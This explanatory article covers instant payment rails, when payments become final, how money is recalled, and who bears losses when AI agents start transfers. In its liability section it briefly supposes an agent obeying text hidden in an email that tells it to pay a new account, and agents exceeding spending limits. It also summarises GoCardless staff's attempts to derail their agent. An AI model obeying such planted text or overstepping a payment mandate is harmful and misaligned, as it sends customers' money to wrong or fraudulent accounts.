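# Instant payments that cannot be reversed, and human approval of transfers started by AI agents

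## What happens when an AI agent starts an instant payment?

An instant payment is a transfer between bank accounts that reaches the payee within seconds, at any hour of any day. Banks exchange these transfers over shared payment systems called rails. The United States has FedNow and RTP, the United Kingdom has Faster Payments, and the euro area has SEPA Instant. On all four, the payer loses the right to cancel almost as soon as the money moves, so getting a mistaken payment back depends largely on the recipient.

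People start many instant payments by hand or through a program that repeats a fixed instruction, such as a standing order that sends the same sum to the same account every month. An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps and uses tools, and developers have begun to give agents tools that start payments. The agent works out the payee and the amount each time from whatever documents and messages it can reach. Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article in the monthly report of Germany's central bank, describes the most autonomous version, in which the agent chooses the means of payment, the moment and the route, and starts the payment under a mandate (a permission given in advance, within limits) without fresh authorisation from a person. The article also warns that agents decide probabilistically, so nobody can fully predict or reproduce what they do.

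For instant payments started by AI agents, banks and their customers need to decide whether a person should approve each one before the bank sends it, or whether automatic limits and a check afterwards are enough.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a small American building firm has given an agent access to its mailbox, accounting software and bank account. At seven on a Friday evening, a supplier's invoice for $9,400 arrives by email. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the due date. If the firm has set it up to do so, the agent also compares the invoice with the purchase order and with earlier payments to the same supplier. It then proposes a payment order, an instruction to pay a stated amount to a stated payee. No money has moved yet, so a wrong digit has not cost the firm anything.

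The next step is to choose a payment rail. The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, noted in December 2025 that an agent can weigh cost, speed, liquidity and fraud risk, choose between FedNow, other real-time payments and ACH (the older American system that handles payments in batches), and start the transaction itself. Ordinary software already does part of this. The Paypers' *Unit launches real-time payments via RTP* (2026) describes the platform of Unit, a company whose clients build financial products on its software. The platform checks whether the payee's bank can receive RTP payments before it sends anything, and a client's code can fall back to ACH if the bank cannot.

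The order now reaches the firm's bank. The bank's systems check that the order comes from someone entitled to give it, that the account holds enough money and that the sum is within the account's limits. They also check for signs of fraud, and the bank must have procedures for screening customers against sanctions lists. For most payments, no employee sees any of this. These checks reliably establish whether the payer may send the money, but they are much worse at establishing whether the payer owes it, because the bank has probably never seen the purchase order.

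The paying bank then sends the payment order to the rail, a step called submission. The rail passes the order to the receiving bank, which replies that it accepts the payment or rejects it, for instance because the account has closed. If the receiving bank accepts, the two banks settle and the payee gets the money. The Federal Reserve's *FedNow® Service Operating Procedures* (2025) explains that on FedNow, banks settle through entries in their accounts at the Federal Reserve, and the payee has full access to the funds immediately.

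A rejection is fairly harmless because the agent receives a code and can try again, but a missing response is harder to handle. Unit's platform marks unresolved payments as timed out and has a safeguard that stops a retry from paying twice. An agent without that safeguard, or one that treats the timeout as a failure and creates a new order, could pay the same invoice twice.

The payment takes seconds from submission to credit. By 7:01, the $9,400 is in the supplier's account, or in a stranger's account if someone tampered with the invoice.

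### The four rails

The Federal Reserve launched FedNow in July 2023 and raised the limit on a single payment from $1 million to $10 million in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million*, 2025). The quarterly table in the Federal Reserve's *FedNow* (2026) shows about 5.0 million payments worth $274.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an average of roughly $55,000. According to Banking Dive, about 1,800 banks and credit unions had joined by July 2026, so the service could reach about half of American savings and checking accounts.

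RTP is FedNow's private competitor. The Clearing House, which large banks own, launched it in 2017. RTP's limit has also been $10 million since February 2025 (Digital Transactions, 2026). The Richmond Fed counted 128 million RTP payments worth $480 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an average of $3,750. The Clearing House's *Cash Flow Needs from Consumers and Businesses Drive New RTP® Network Volume* (2026) claims that the network carries 98% of the country's bank-to-bank instant payments. FedNow's own count of 2.7 million payments for the same quarter supports this figure.

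Faster Payments is the oldest of the four. Pay.UK runs it, and it dates from 2008, according to Carter's *Real-time payments in Europe vs FedNow in the US*. *Monthly Statistics March 2026* (2026) lists 521 million payments for that month. Of these, 449 million were single immediate payments, and the rest were mostly standing orders and payments customers had scheduled. For the last quarter of 2025, *Quarterly Statistical Report 2025 Q4* (2026) lists 1.5 billion payments worth almost £1.3 trillion, or an average of somewhat under £900 each.

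SEPA Instant, launched in 2017, is a common set of rules for instant transfers in euros, which several clearing systems process. Take-up was slow until the EU legislated. Since October 2025, Carter notes, payment providers have had to offer instant transfers at the same fee as ordinary ones. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) found that instant transfers made up 25% of credit transfers by number, but only 8% by value, in the euro area's retail payment systems in the second half of 2025. The ECB's own instant settlement system, TIPS, handled 2.47 billion transactions in 2025, up from 1.35 billion the year before, according to its annual review (ECB, 2026).

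In the first quarter of 2026, the mean payment on FedNow was about $99,000, more than 25 times the mean on RTP, the other American rail. A rule for human approval that makes sense for a company's supplier payments could be absurd for a worker drawing $80 of wages early. The networks' payment limits don't settle which rule is suitable either, because a bank can set much lower limits for its own customers.

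### What slower payments leave time for

If the building firm's agent had used ACH, its Friday order would not have gone out that night. ACH payments settle only on business days, and bank wires stop at the end of each business day. According to Unit's announcement, there are 114 days in 2026 on which neither settles (104 weekend days and ten Federal Reserve holidays). A bookkeeper who checked the weekend's orders early on Monday might still have found the bad invoice before the bank sent the batch.

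Even same-day ACH, the quicker form of ACH, keeps some of this delay. PYMNTS's *Same Day ACH Volume Jumps 37% as Businesses Fill the Gap* reports 470.4 million same-day payments worth $1.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Each had to be approved and submitted before a cut-off time. A firm that works to a cut-off tends to gather its payments, have someone look over the list and release them together, so the delay provides a natural point for human review.

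The delay in slower payments helps only if someone checks during those hours and recognises the error. Nobody designed it as a safety device, and its value is easy to overstate. Wires are also fast and hard to reverse, but they operate only during office hours. Instant payments remove the delay outside those hours too, when a firm's staff are least likely to be watching. Nick Stanescu, who heads FedNow, says in PYMNTS's *FedNow Head Watches Banks Race to Catch Nonbanks as Growth Surges* that weekend volume is strong.

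Slower payment systems are still widely used. Bacs, the UK's batch system for salaries and Direct Debits, carried 577 million payments in March 2026, more than Faster Payments did. An agent, or the people who configure it, will often be able to choose a slower payment that someone can still stop the next morning instead of one that arrives the same night.

### Whose agent, and who can approve

Banks and larger companies have long used maker-checker control, in which one party, the maker, prepares a payment and another, the checker, approves it before it goes out. The checker may catch a mistake, and a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. When an AI agent prepares the payment, the agent is the maker, and the obvious choice for checker is a person.

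A human check works only as well as the checker's own information. A manager who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice cannot tell that the agent copied the account number wrongly. She needs the invoice itself or, better, the supplier's details from an earlier payment.

Who can check a payment depends on whose agent started it. A bank's agent works inside the bank's operations. It might refund a customer whom the bank charged twice, repair a payment stuck because of a missing field, or move the bank's money between accounts so that each holds enough. The Bundesbank article identifies uses of this last kind in planning, bundling and submitting payments and in managing liquidity. The checker here is an employee, so the bank can train her, give her access to its records and put someone on the night shift.

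Repairs look like the most natural starting point. In Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026), published by the body that governs ACH, Chetan Cariappa of the software company Intellect Design Arena says that payment organisations spend huge effort investigating such exceptions, and that much of the work follows a repeatable pattern. He thinks AI is good at identifying the problem, gathering the supporting data and recommending a correction. If AI only recommends the correction, an employee still takes the last step.

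A customer's agent pays bills or buys things for an account holder. Only the customer or, in a company, someone the company has authorised can really approve its payments. A bank employee can stop a transfer that looks like fraud, but she can't know what the customer wanted to buy. The bank can send a request to the customer's phone and wait, but it can't make sure the customer is awake or reads the request. If the agent's order arrives through the same channel as orders the customer types, the bank may not know that an agent is involved.

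FedNow's procedures let a bank authorise an outside company, including one that is not a financial institution, to start messages on the bank's behalf. The rules that bind the bank then apply to that company too. An agent run by such a company therefore acts for the bank, even though no bank employee operates it.

### How far deployment has gone

In September 2026, the Bundesbank judged that agentic payments have a small market share and are mostly at an early stage of development. Practitioners on Nacha's June panel were wary of them. Jagdeep Sahota, who founded the consultancy Luminary Advisors, said he would not yet let a model decide on its own to move money, citing the damage a single misdirected payment could do to a bank's reputation.

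Much of the early activity has been on card networks. The Atlanta Fed lists Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol among the products launched in 2025. The Paypers' *Santander and Mastercard finalise EU agentic payment* describes a live payment that an agent made in March 2026 through Agent Pay and Santander's real systems. This was a pilot under controlled conditions, in which the agent bought a T-shirt, according to LBC's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent*. Accounts made for agents have also begun to appear. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) covers a business account from the payments company Ant International that agents can use to move money under set permissions.

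On 22 September 2026, the payment company GoCardless (2026) announced the UK's first "agentic account-to-account payment", a donation to the anti-poverty charity Trussell. This is the case that sounds closest to an agent sending an instant payment. GoCardless built it within AI Live Testing, a programme of the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The donor chats with an agent on a website, asks about the charity's work and picks a monthly sum from a short menu starting at £5.

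The payment was a Direct Debit, in which the payer signs a mandate and the payee's side then collects the money, so the agent didn't send any money. The first collection went through a few days after the donor set it up. Under the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, a payer's bank must refund money taken in error. A Direct Debit is therefore nearly the opposite of an instant payment in both speed and reversibility.

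The agent's part was also narrower than the announcement might suggest. GoCardless's *How we collected the UK's first agentic account-to-account payment with Trussell* (2026) describes the agent as "driving the process to capture bank details". The company's later engineering account, *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026), explains that the payer enters and confirms those details in a secure form that opens inside the chat. The agent receives only status messages, such as a notice that the payer has confirmed. GoCardless's systems fix the amount to the chosen option before the conversation starts, and they, rather than the agent, determine whether the payment went through. Staff held almost 400 conversations trying to derail the agent, and GoCardless says the agent declined or steered back to donations every time. That is encouraging, but the company was testing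 its own product, and the design left the agent little room to do harm.

The same GoCardless system can also take one-off bank payments. In the UK, these normally travel over Faster Payments, so the money moves at once, but the payer first approves each payment in their own banking app.

There are few publicly documented cases of an agent sending money over any of the four rails on its own authority, and neither the Santander pilot nor the Trussell donation is one. Part of the reason may be that an agent can't start an instant payment from a bank that doesn't send any. Carter notes that a year after FedNow's launch, only 40% of the connected institutions had signed up to send payments as well as receive them. The situation could be different in India and Brazil, whose instant systems are far more widely used.

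Citi's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that instant payments suit purchases by agents especially well because they are fast and final, and carry detailed data for matching each payment to its order. Citi has a commercial interest in this view because it sells payment services, but the argument is reasonable from the merchant's side. A shop that ships goods on an agent's order wants to know that it will keep the money. But finality also means that a customer whose agent ordered the wrong thing can't reverse the payment.

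## When does an instant payment become final, and can it be called back?

An instant payment becomes final within seconds of submission, meaning that it is legally complete and neither the payer nor the paying bank can cancel it. On all four rails, the paying bank can still ask the receiving bank to send the money back, using a message called a return request. Whether any money comes back generally depends on the receiving bank, often on the payee's consent, and on how much is left in the payee's account.

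The payer's chances of getting the money back also depend on the kind of mistake. An AI agent's owner has a much better claim if the agent pays the same invoice twice than if it buys the wrong thing.

### How a FedNow payment becomes final

Suppose the building firm's bank sends the $9,400 over FedNow. The time stamp on the bank's message starts a timeout clock. FedNow checks, among other things, that no earlier message has used the same identification number, that the amount is within the limit and that both banks are connected. Before any money moves, FedNow sends the receiving bank the contents of the order so that the bank can indicate whether it intends to accept. This procedure comes from the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), which sets the terms for banks using the service.

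The receiving bank should use reasonable means to check that it has an account for the payee. It can then accept the payment, reject it, or accept it "without posting", which means it takes the money but doesn't credit the payee yet. If the bank doesn't reply within the time limit, FedNow rejects the payment.

Under the Federal Reserve's operating procedures, a payment that the bank accepts in time is final when FedNow records the debit and credit between the two banks, even if their account balances update slightly later.

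Regulation J, the federal regulation that covers FedNow transfers, then requires the receiving bank to credit the payee immediately once it accepts the payment (section 210.44(b)(1), in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service*, 2022). The operating procedures allow a few seconds at most. By the time the firm's owner sees a notification on her phone, the payee may already have moved the money to another bank.

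The firm loses the right to cancel slightly earlier, when its bank submits the order. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model law on bank transfers that American states have adopted, lets a customer cancel an order if the bank receives notice in time to act before it sends the order on. A firm can use this right while a wire waits for a clerk to release it at four o'clock, but has almost no chance to use it if software submits the order a second after the agent creates it.

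A bank can't normally give FedNow an order for a future day, so a payment scheduled for Monday stays with the firm's bank over the weekend, and the firm can still cancel it on Sunday.

FedNow offers limited protection against paying twice. If the paying bank receives no response, it should wait at least 25 seconds from the message's time stamp before asking FedNow for the payment's status. If FedNow has no record of the message, the bank can resend it with the same identification number, which lets FedNow detect a second copy. This check fails if an AI agent reacts to the missing response by creating a new order, because the new order gets a new number and looks like a separate payment. The circular requires banks to inquire before sending an order that might be a duplicate, but a bank can only do so if it recognises the new order as a possible duplicate.

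### When the receiving bank suspects the payee

"Accept without posting" is an exception to immediate payment. The transfer between the two banks is final, but the payee can't use the money yet. Under section 210.44(b)(3) of Regulation J, the payee's bank can ask for this extra time if it has reasonable cause to believe that the payee is not entitled or permitted to receive the payment. During that time, the bank has the money but has not legally accepted the payment order.

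The bank must investigate and either pay the payee or reject the payment by midnight Eastern Time on the next business day. It can take longer only if the law might forbid both paying and rejecting. For a payment that arrives on Friday evening, the deadline is midnight on Monday. If the bank rejects the payment, it has to return the funds.

The Federal Reserve designed this option for banks that screen payments in real time for legal or compliance reasons and find a possible match. It could stop a payment to someone on a sanctions list, but it is unlikely to stop many of the errors an agent might make, because the receiving bank knows even less than the paying bank about whether the firm owes the money.

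### Asking for the money back on FedNow

Once the payee has been paid, the paying bank's main tool is the return request (message code camt.056), which identifies the original payment and gives a reason. Banks should send it within 60 calendar days of settlement, although this limit doesn't apply to requests that report fraud.

The receiving bank must acknowledge receiving the request. By midnight Eastern Time on the next business day, it should then agree, refuse, offer part of the money or reply that it is still investigating. An investigation should end within ten business days. The Federal Reserve strongly recommends these answer times but does not require them.

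If the bank agrees, it should start a payment return (pacs.004) at the same time. This is a new payment in the opposite direction, and FedNow processes it like the first one. If the payee has spent all but $3,000 of the $9,400, for example, the bank can send back the $3,000 as a partial return. A receiving bank can also return money without a request, for instance because it can't apply the payment to an account.

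FedNow moves money at any hour, but the deadlines for answering return requests follow business days. Suppose the firm's owner notices the error at 7:05 on Friday evening and her bank sends a request at once. The receiving bank has until midnight on Monday to reply, though the payee has been able to spend the money since 7:01 on Friday. If nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, the payee has had the money for 62 hours, and the first answer is due on Tuesday night.

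The request doesn't freeze the money. The circular calls it a nonvalue message, meaning that it creates no entry in any account. The receiving bank must still make reasonable efforts to help the paying bank investigate and correct an error or unauthorised transfer, but it can meet that obligation without returning anything if the payee has already emptied the account.

### Cancelling a payment after the payee's bank has accepted it

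After settlement, a bank can also send a message asking to cancel the original order. Under the 2022 circular, the Federal Reserve Banks do not have to cancel anything, and if they accept the message, they only have to pass it on to the receiving bank. Section 4A-211 of the UCC determines whether the message has any legal effect.

Under section 4A-211, a payment order that the payee's bank has accepted can be cancelled only if two conditions are met. First, the bank must agree, unless the rules of the payment system allow cancellation without its agreement. Second, the order must have been unauthorised or have resulted from one of three mistakes: duplicating a payment, paying someone who wasn't entitled to the money, or paying more than the payee was owed. If the order is cancelled, the payee's bank can recover the money from the payee as far as the law on mistaken payments allows.

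These grounds cover many of the errors an agent could make, such as paying an invoice twice after a timeout, misreading an account number or adding a zero to the amount. They don't cover a payment of the correct sum to the correct shop for goods the customer didn't want, because the shop was entitled to the money.

The tampered invoice is harder to classify. The fraudster was not entitled to the money, but the firm's agent instructed the bank to pay that account. The firm might have to argue in court that this was the kind of mistake the law covers, and by then the money would probably be gone.

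The receiving bank also takes a risk by cooperating. If it takes $9,400 out of a customer's account and the customer was owed the money, the customer may sue. Section 4A-211 therefore makes the party that requests a cancellation liable for the bank's losses and legal costs. The circular lets the paying bank disclaim this liability in its message, but doing so gives the receiving bank less reason to agree.

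The Federal Reserve Banks have since reissued the circular, and their *Operating Circulars* lists an edition effective from April 2026. The Federal Reserve Banks (2025) highlighted only one change to the FedNow terms in the January 2026 rewrite, which was permission to share banks' fraud contacts with other financial institutions. That should help a paying bank find the right person to call, but it gives the bank no new right to the money.

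A bigger change may come from longer payment chains. Regulation J doesn't let a FedNow payment pass through an intermediary bank other than a Federal Reserve Bank. The Federal Reserve Board's proposal *Collection of Checks and Other Items by Federal Reserve Banks* (2026) would amend the regulation to allow other intermediaries, among other changes. Under section 4A-211, cancelling an order sent to a bank in the middle of a chain takes effect only if that bank also cancels the order it sent on. Each extra bank would therefore have to cooperate before the money could come back.

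A payee can still agree to a refund under any of these rules. A regular supplier that receives $94,000 instead of $9,400 will usually want to keep the customer, and it can return the difference or credit it toward later invoices.

### RTP

RTP follows much the same sequence, except that the banks settle with money they have placed in a joint account at the Federal Reserve. The Clearing House says settlement is final at any time on any day.

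The paying bank can't revoke an RTP payment after submitting it. It can send a "request for return of funds", but it can't force the receiving bank to send the money back. The Clearing House's *Document Library* includes guidelines and suggested practices for these requests, and a rule interpretation, in force since July 2024, on returning money after a bank has accepted a payment.

Payments Canada's *RTR Rule 7*, which covers the country's Real-Time Rail, also includes exceptions to "final and irrevocable" payment. It has a separate process for return requests, with set reasons for making them and a provision under which a request can count as rejected.

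### Faster Payments

Payers in the UK and the EU lose the right to cancel earlier than payers in the United States. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer generally can't revoke an order once her bank has received it, even if the bank hasn't yet submitted it. If the payment is scheduled for a later date, she can usually cancel until the end of the business day before. So when an AI agent orders an immediate payment, its owner generally loses the right to cancel as soon as the bank receives the order.

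Banks on Faster Payments add up what they owe one another and settle the difference at set times on working days. A payee can therefore spend money on Saturday that the banks won't settle between themselves until Monday, and the payer can't cancel the payment in the meantime.

UK banks have an industry process called Credit Payment Recovery for payments sent to the wrong account. After the customer reports the error, her bank should contact the receiving bank within two working days. If the evidence of a mistake is clear and the recipient doesn't dispute it, the customer should get the money back within 20 working days of reporting the error. If the recipient claims to be entitled to the money, the banks can't settle the dispute and the customer may have to go to court.

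When a customer has given the wrong account details, the law requires her bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money and the receiving bank to cooperate. If they do not recover the money, she can ask in writing for the information she needs to bring a legal claim. The EU has the same rule.

These provisions are designed for errors such as a mistyped account number, so they work fairly well when an agent misreads a digit on an invoice. They are less useful when the agent accurately copies an account number that a fraudster put on the invoice. UK banks handle those cases under separate rules on scams, which also affect who bears the loss.

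### SEPA Instant

EU law requires the payee's bank to credit an instant transfer within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. During this time, the payee's bank confirms whether it accepts the transfer. Once it confirms that it does, it makes the money available immediately, and the payer's bank can no longer withdraw the payment.

SEPA Instant nevertheless has two procedures for asking for money back. The first is a recall, which the paying bank can use for a duplicate, a technical problem that produced a wrong payment, or fraud. The bank has ten business days to send a recall for a duplicate or a technical problem, and 13 months for fraud. The second is a request for recall by the payer, which covers other reasons, such as a wrong account number or amount, and which the bank can send up to 13 months after the payment.

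In both procedures, the receiving bank has 15 business days to answer. It may refuse because the account is closed or doesn't contain enough money, or because the payee objects or doesn't respond. National law and the bank's contract with its customer determine whether it can take the money without the payee's permission, so even an obvious duplicate may take longer to recall in some countries than in others.

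Faulty agent software could lead to disputes over which procedure applies. If an agent sends the same payment order 40 times, its owner has a clear case for a recall because the payments are duplicates. If the agent invents an invoice and pays it once, the payment system has worked as intended, though the owner might call this a technical problem. The bank would probably have to use the slower and weaker request on the payer's behalf.

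| Rail | Payer's last chance to cancel | When the payment is final | What the paying bank can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNow | Before the paying bank submits the order | When FedNow records the debit and credit between the banks | Send a return request, normally within 60 days. The receiving bank should answer by the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. |
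| RTP | Before the paying bank submits the order | When the accepted payment settles, within seconds | Send a request for return of funds, following The Clearing House's guidelines. |
| Faster Payments | Before the paying bank receives the order | When the receiving bank accepts, usually within seconds | Start Credit Payment Recovery within two working days of the customer's report. An undisputed refund should take at most 20 working days. |
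| SEPA Instant | Before the paying bank receives the order | When the receiving bank accepts, within ten seconds | Send a recall within ten business days, or 13 months for fraud. For other reasons, pass on the payer's request within 13 months. The receiving bank has 15 business days to answer. |

### What is new compared with wires

Irrevocable payments are much older than instant payments. The Federal Register (2025) describes settlement over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, as immediate, final and irrevocable. A single Fedwire transfer can be as large as one cent under $10 billion, about a thousand times FedNow's limit. Payments over CHAPS, the Bank of England's system for large sterling transfers, are also final when they settle. Article 4A applies to American wires too, so a company that wired $2 million to the wrong account faces much the same legal obstacles to recovering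 the money as one that used FedNow.

Companies therefore have decades of experience with wires, which they can't take back. Many responded by having one employee enter each wire and another approve it, a practice called maker-checker control. This was practical because they sent few wires, the sums were large and the system closed at the end of the day.

The Clearing House (2026) reported that RTP, its instant payment network, set a record on 1 May 2026 with 2.27 million payments worth $8.62 billion, an average of about 26 payments a second. No single company sends nearly that many, but an AI agent could easily send a few hundred small payments overnight.

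Small payments are also harder to recover in practice, even though the rules on finality are no stricter for them. If an agent overpays 300 contractors by $80 each, the total loss is $24,000, but the firm's bank may have to send 300 requests to dozens of other banks, and each request could cost more than $80 to handle. A single mistaken wire for $24,000 would be much easier to pursue.

The difference in operating hours will shrink. According to Forvis Mazars (2025), an accounting and consulting firm, the Federal Reserve Board has approved Fedwire operations on Sundays and weekday holidays, and the Reserve Banks expect to start phasing these in no earlier than 2028.

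### How ACH reversals differ

ACH gives the payer a stronger position than any of the four instant rails. Under Nacha's rules, a company that has sent an ACH payment by mistake can have its bank send a reversal, a debit that takes the money back out of the payee's account. It normally has five banking days after settlement to do this. Permitted reasons include a duplicate payment, the wrong payee and the wrong amount. A company can't reverse a payment merely because it has changed its mind about a purchase.

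On an instant rail, the paying bank can ask for a payment back, and the receiving bank decides whether to return it. With an ACH reversal, the paying bank withdraws the money without the payee's prior agreement, and the payee has to object afterwards if the withdrawal was improper.

A reversal still fails if the account is empty, because the receiving bank can return the debit unpaid. This leaves the payer in much the same position as someone whose return request has failed. A fraudster can defeat either method by withdrawing the money the morning it arrives.

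ACH payments can also be returned because the payee doesn't want them. Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026) includes a provision requiring the receiving bank to return a payment its customer declines, unless the account doesn't hold enough money, the law prohibits the return, or the bank itself has a claim on the funds. This helps when an honest payee notices an error, but a dishonest payee has no reason to decline the payment.

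The delay before an ACH batch goes out probably protects the payer more than the right to reverse does. If the building firm's bookkeeper doesn't find the false invoice until the day after settlement, she can attempt a reversal, but she has to hope the fraudster hasn't moved the money yet.

### How much money comes back

The recovery share is the part of a wrong payment that the payer gets back after someone finds the error. There are few public figures on how often return requests succeed on instant rails. The most useful evidence comes from fraud, but it needs careful interpretation because banks often refund victims with the banks' own money. Such a refund reduces the customer's loss, but the fraudster still has the original payment.

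British figures from before the current reimbursement rules are therefore more informative than recent ones. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, reported that customers lost £354.3 million in 2018 to scams in which they authorised the payment themselves. Banks returned £82.6 million, or about 23%. Most of these payments went over Faster Payments. Some refunds were probably goodwill payments by the banks, so the share recovered from fraudsters' accounts was likely lower than 23%.

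American figures look better. The FBI reported that its team for freezing the proceeds of online fraud, which works by asking banks to hold the money, froze about two-thirds of the roughly $850 million at stake in the cases it took on in 2024. These cases are not typical of fraud as a whole, because the team tends to act when the money might still be stopped. Many involve wire transfers large enough to justify an urgent phone call between banks and police. Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it.

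The chance of recovering stolen money seems to depend partly on how quickly the victim reports the fraud. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, told banks in 2016 that it had more success recovering fraudulent wires when victims reported them within 24 hours. Fraudsters can use instant payments to move stolen money through several accounts in that time. Each of these transfers is also final, so the victim's bank may have to trace the money to a third or fourth bank that has never dealt with the victim.

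These figures don't apply directly to every mistake an agent might make. A fraudster expects to be caught and empties the account quickly, but a supplier who has been paid twice may not notice until someone calls. The share recovered from duplicate payments and overpayments to regular suppliers is therefore probably much higher than 23%, and it should depend less on finding the error within hours. The British figure is a more realistic guide for a payment to a stranger's account number that came from a forged invoice.

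## Who bears the loss when an agent's payment was wrong?

When a customer's agent gets a payment wrong, the customer usually bears the loss unless the law treats the payment as unauthorised. Roughly, a payment is authorised if the account holder consented to it or gave someone else the power to make it. Banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, even if they can't get the money back from the payee, but they have much narrower duties to refund authorised ones. When a bank's own agent makes the mistake, the bank has to correct the customer's account and pursue the payee itself.

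Lawmakers wrote the main rules before AI agents existed, so lawyers have to apply the existing wording to payments made by agents. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants in a June 2026 meeting expected the first lawsuits soon.

### Four ways to lose $9,400

The building firm's agent could send the wrong payment for at least four reasons:

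- **The agent misreads a valid instruction.** The owner tells it to pay the supplier's invoice, and it gets a digit of the account number wrong.
- **The agent exceeds its permission.** The owner has set a limit of $5,000 per payment, and the agent pays $9,400 anyway. The Clifford Chance meeting discussed a milder case, in which a shopper sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202.
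- **An outsider manipulates the agent.** Someone hides text in an email telling the agent to pay a new account. The owner never sees it.
- **The payer is deceived.** A fraudster phones the owner, pretends to be the supplier and gives her new account details. She tells the agent to use them, and it does exactly what she asked.

The firm's bank may be unable to tell these cases apart, because in each one it receives an order that passes its security checks and names an existing account.

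### American businesses

Article 4A of the UCC, which covers business payments, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a separate device. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 briefing from the law firm Goodwin, explains that a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it, provided the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

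This means the business bears the loss from most agent errors. If the business has given its agent the credentials that the procedure relies on, a payment based on a misread invoice passes the same check as a correct one.

If an agent exceeds its permission, who bears the loss depends on where the firm set the limit. Under section 4A-202, a bank that relies on the security procedure must also have complied with any written agreement or instruction restricting which orders it may accept. If the firm has told its bank in writing to refuse any order from the agent above $5,000 and the bank accepts one for $9,400, the bank can no longer rely on the procedure to hold the firm responsible. If the firm set the limit only in the agent's own settings, the bank didn't know about it, and the firm probably bears the loss.

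If an outsider manipulates a business's agent, the business can also argue that Section 4A-203 returns the loss to the bank. The business must prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through its own systems or information. This exception protects a firm when criminals break into the bank, but it is much less likely to help when the firm's agent followed instructions that a criminal sent to the firm's mailbox.

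Section 4A-205 of Article 4A also covers mistakes, but only if the firm and the bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a check for duplicate payments. If the firm follows the procedure and the bank doesn't, the firm need not pay for an error that the bank would have caught by following it. Without such an agreement, the firm must pay for a duplicate order.

Losses from wrong account numbers usually fall on the firm too. The payee's bank may rely on the number in an order even if the name in the order is someone else's, as long as it doesn't know the two conflict. According to the commentary on Regulation J in the eCFR, a non-bank payer is not bound by this rule if it had no notice that banks might rely on the number. Banks commonly put that notice in their account agreements.

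If a fraudster deceives the owner herself, she has authorised the payment and the firm bears the loss.

### The 60-day notice period

Section 210.43(c) of Regulation J sets a period of 60 calendar days for reporting unauthorised or wrongly executed FedNow orders. The period applies to whoever sends an order to a Federal Reserve Bank, normally the payer's bank. The building firm doesn't send orders to the Federal Reserve, so the period doesn't govern its claim against its own bank.

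The penalty for missing the deadline is also mild. The paying bank loses interest on any refund the Reserve Bank owes it, but can still claim the refund. At 4% a year, two months' interest on $9,400 is about $62. Section 4A-505 ends the claim if the customer does not object within one year after receiving notice of the payment. The firm also has one year to object to its own bank, but only up to 90 days if it wants interest.

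Neither deadline creates a right to a refund. A firm that reports an authorised payment within an hour rather than after ten months is more likely to recover the money, but its claim against its bank is no stronger.

### American consumers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, give consumers much stronger protection. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50. If she takes longer, the maximum is $500. Her liability is unlimited only for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised one, and only if an earlier report would have prevented them. The bank can't increase these amounts because she was careless,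 for instance by writing her PIN on the card.

The consumer's right to a refund doesn't depend on whether the bank can recover the money. The Regulation J commentary confirms that a bank must refund an unauthorised FedNow transfer even if it has no right to reverse the payment or to get a refund from the Federal Reserve.

It is hard to say whether an agent's payment counts as unauthorised. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), another law firm, quotes Regulation E, which defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account.

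Goodwin relies on this exception and considers the matter largely settled. On its reading, a consumer who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is liable for the resulting transfers, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. If she tells her agent to spend up to $100 and it spends $2,000, she bears the loss. Goodwin says she is not liable if she had already told the bank that the agent no longer had permission, or if the bank breached its own security procedures.

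The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the same exception as an open question. The association represents banks, which would benefit if Goodwin were right, so its doubts deserve some weight. The paper asks whether authorising an AI agent counts as providing an access device, and what happens if someone compromises the agent. It also points out that the exception doesn't apply if a third party got the device through fraud or robbery, and that the bank has to prove a transfer was authorised.

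Consumer groups attended the association's 2025 symposium under rules that kept their comments anonymous, so the paper can't be taken as their position. In January 2026, the association found that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents and consumer payments, so no official ruling supports Goodwin's view.

Goodwin's conclusion is more convincing for some failures than for others. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If a company operates the agent, the consumer has arguably given her credentials to that company. If she runs the agent on her own laptop, the transfer looks like one she started herself. Either way, she would struggle to argue that a transfer was unauthorised if the agent misread her instruction, and probably also if it overspent.

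A manipulated agent is a harder case for Goodwin, because the consumer gave the criminal nothing and never wanted the payment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation E, has advised since 2021 that a transfer is unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing her login details and then uses them. A criminal who hijacks her agent achieves much the same effect, although he never holds the login details, so the consumer has a good argument for a refund.

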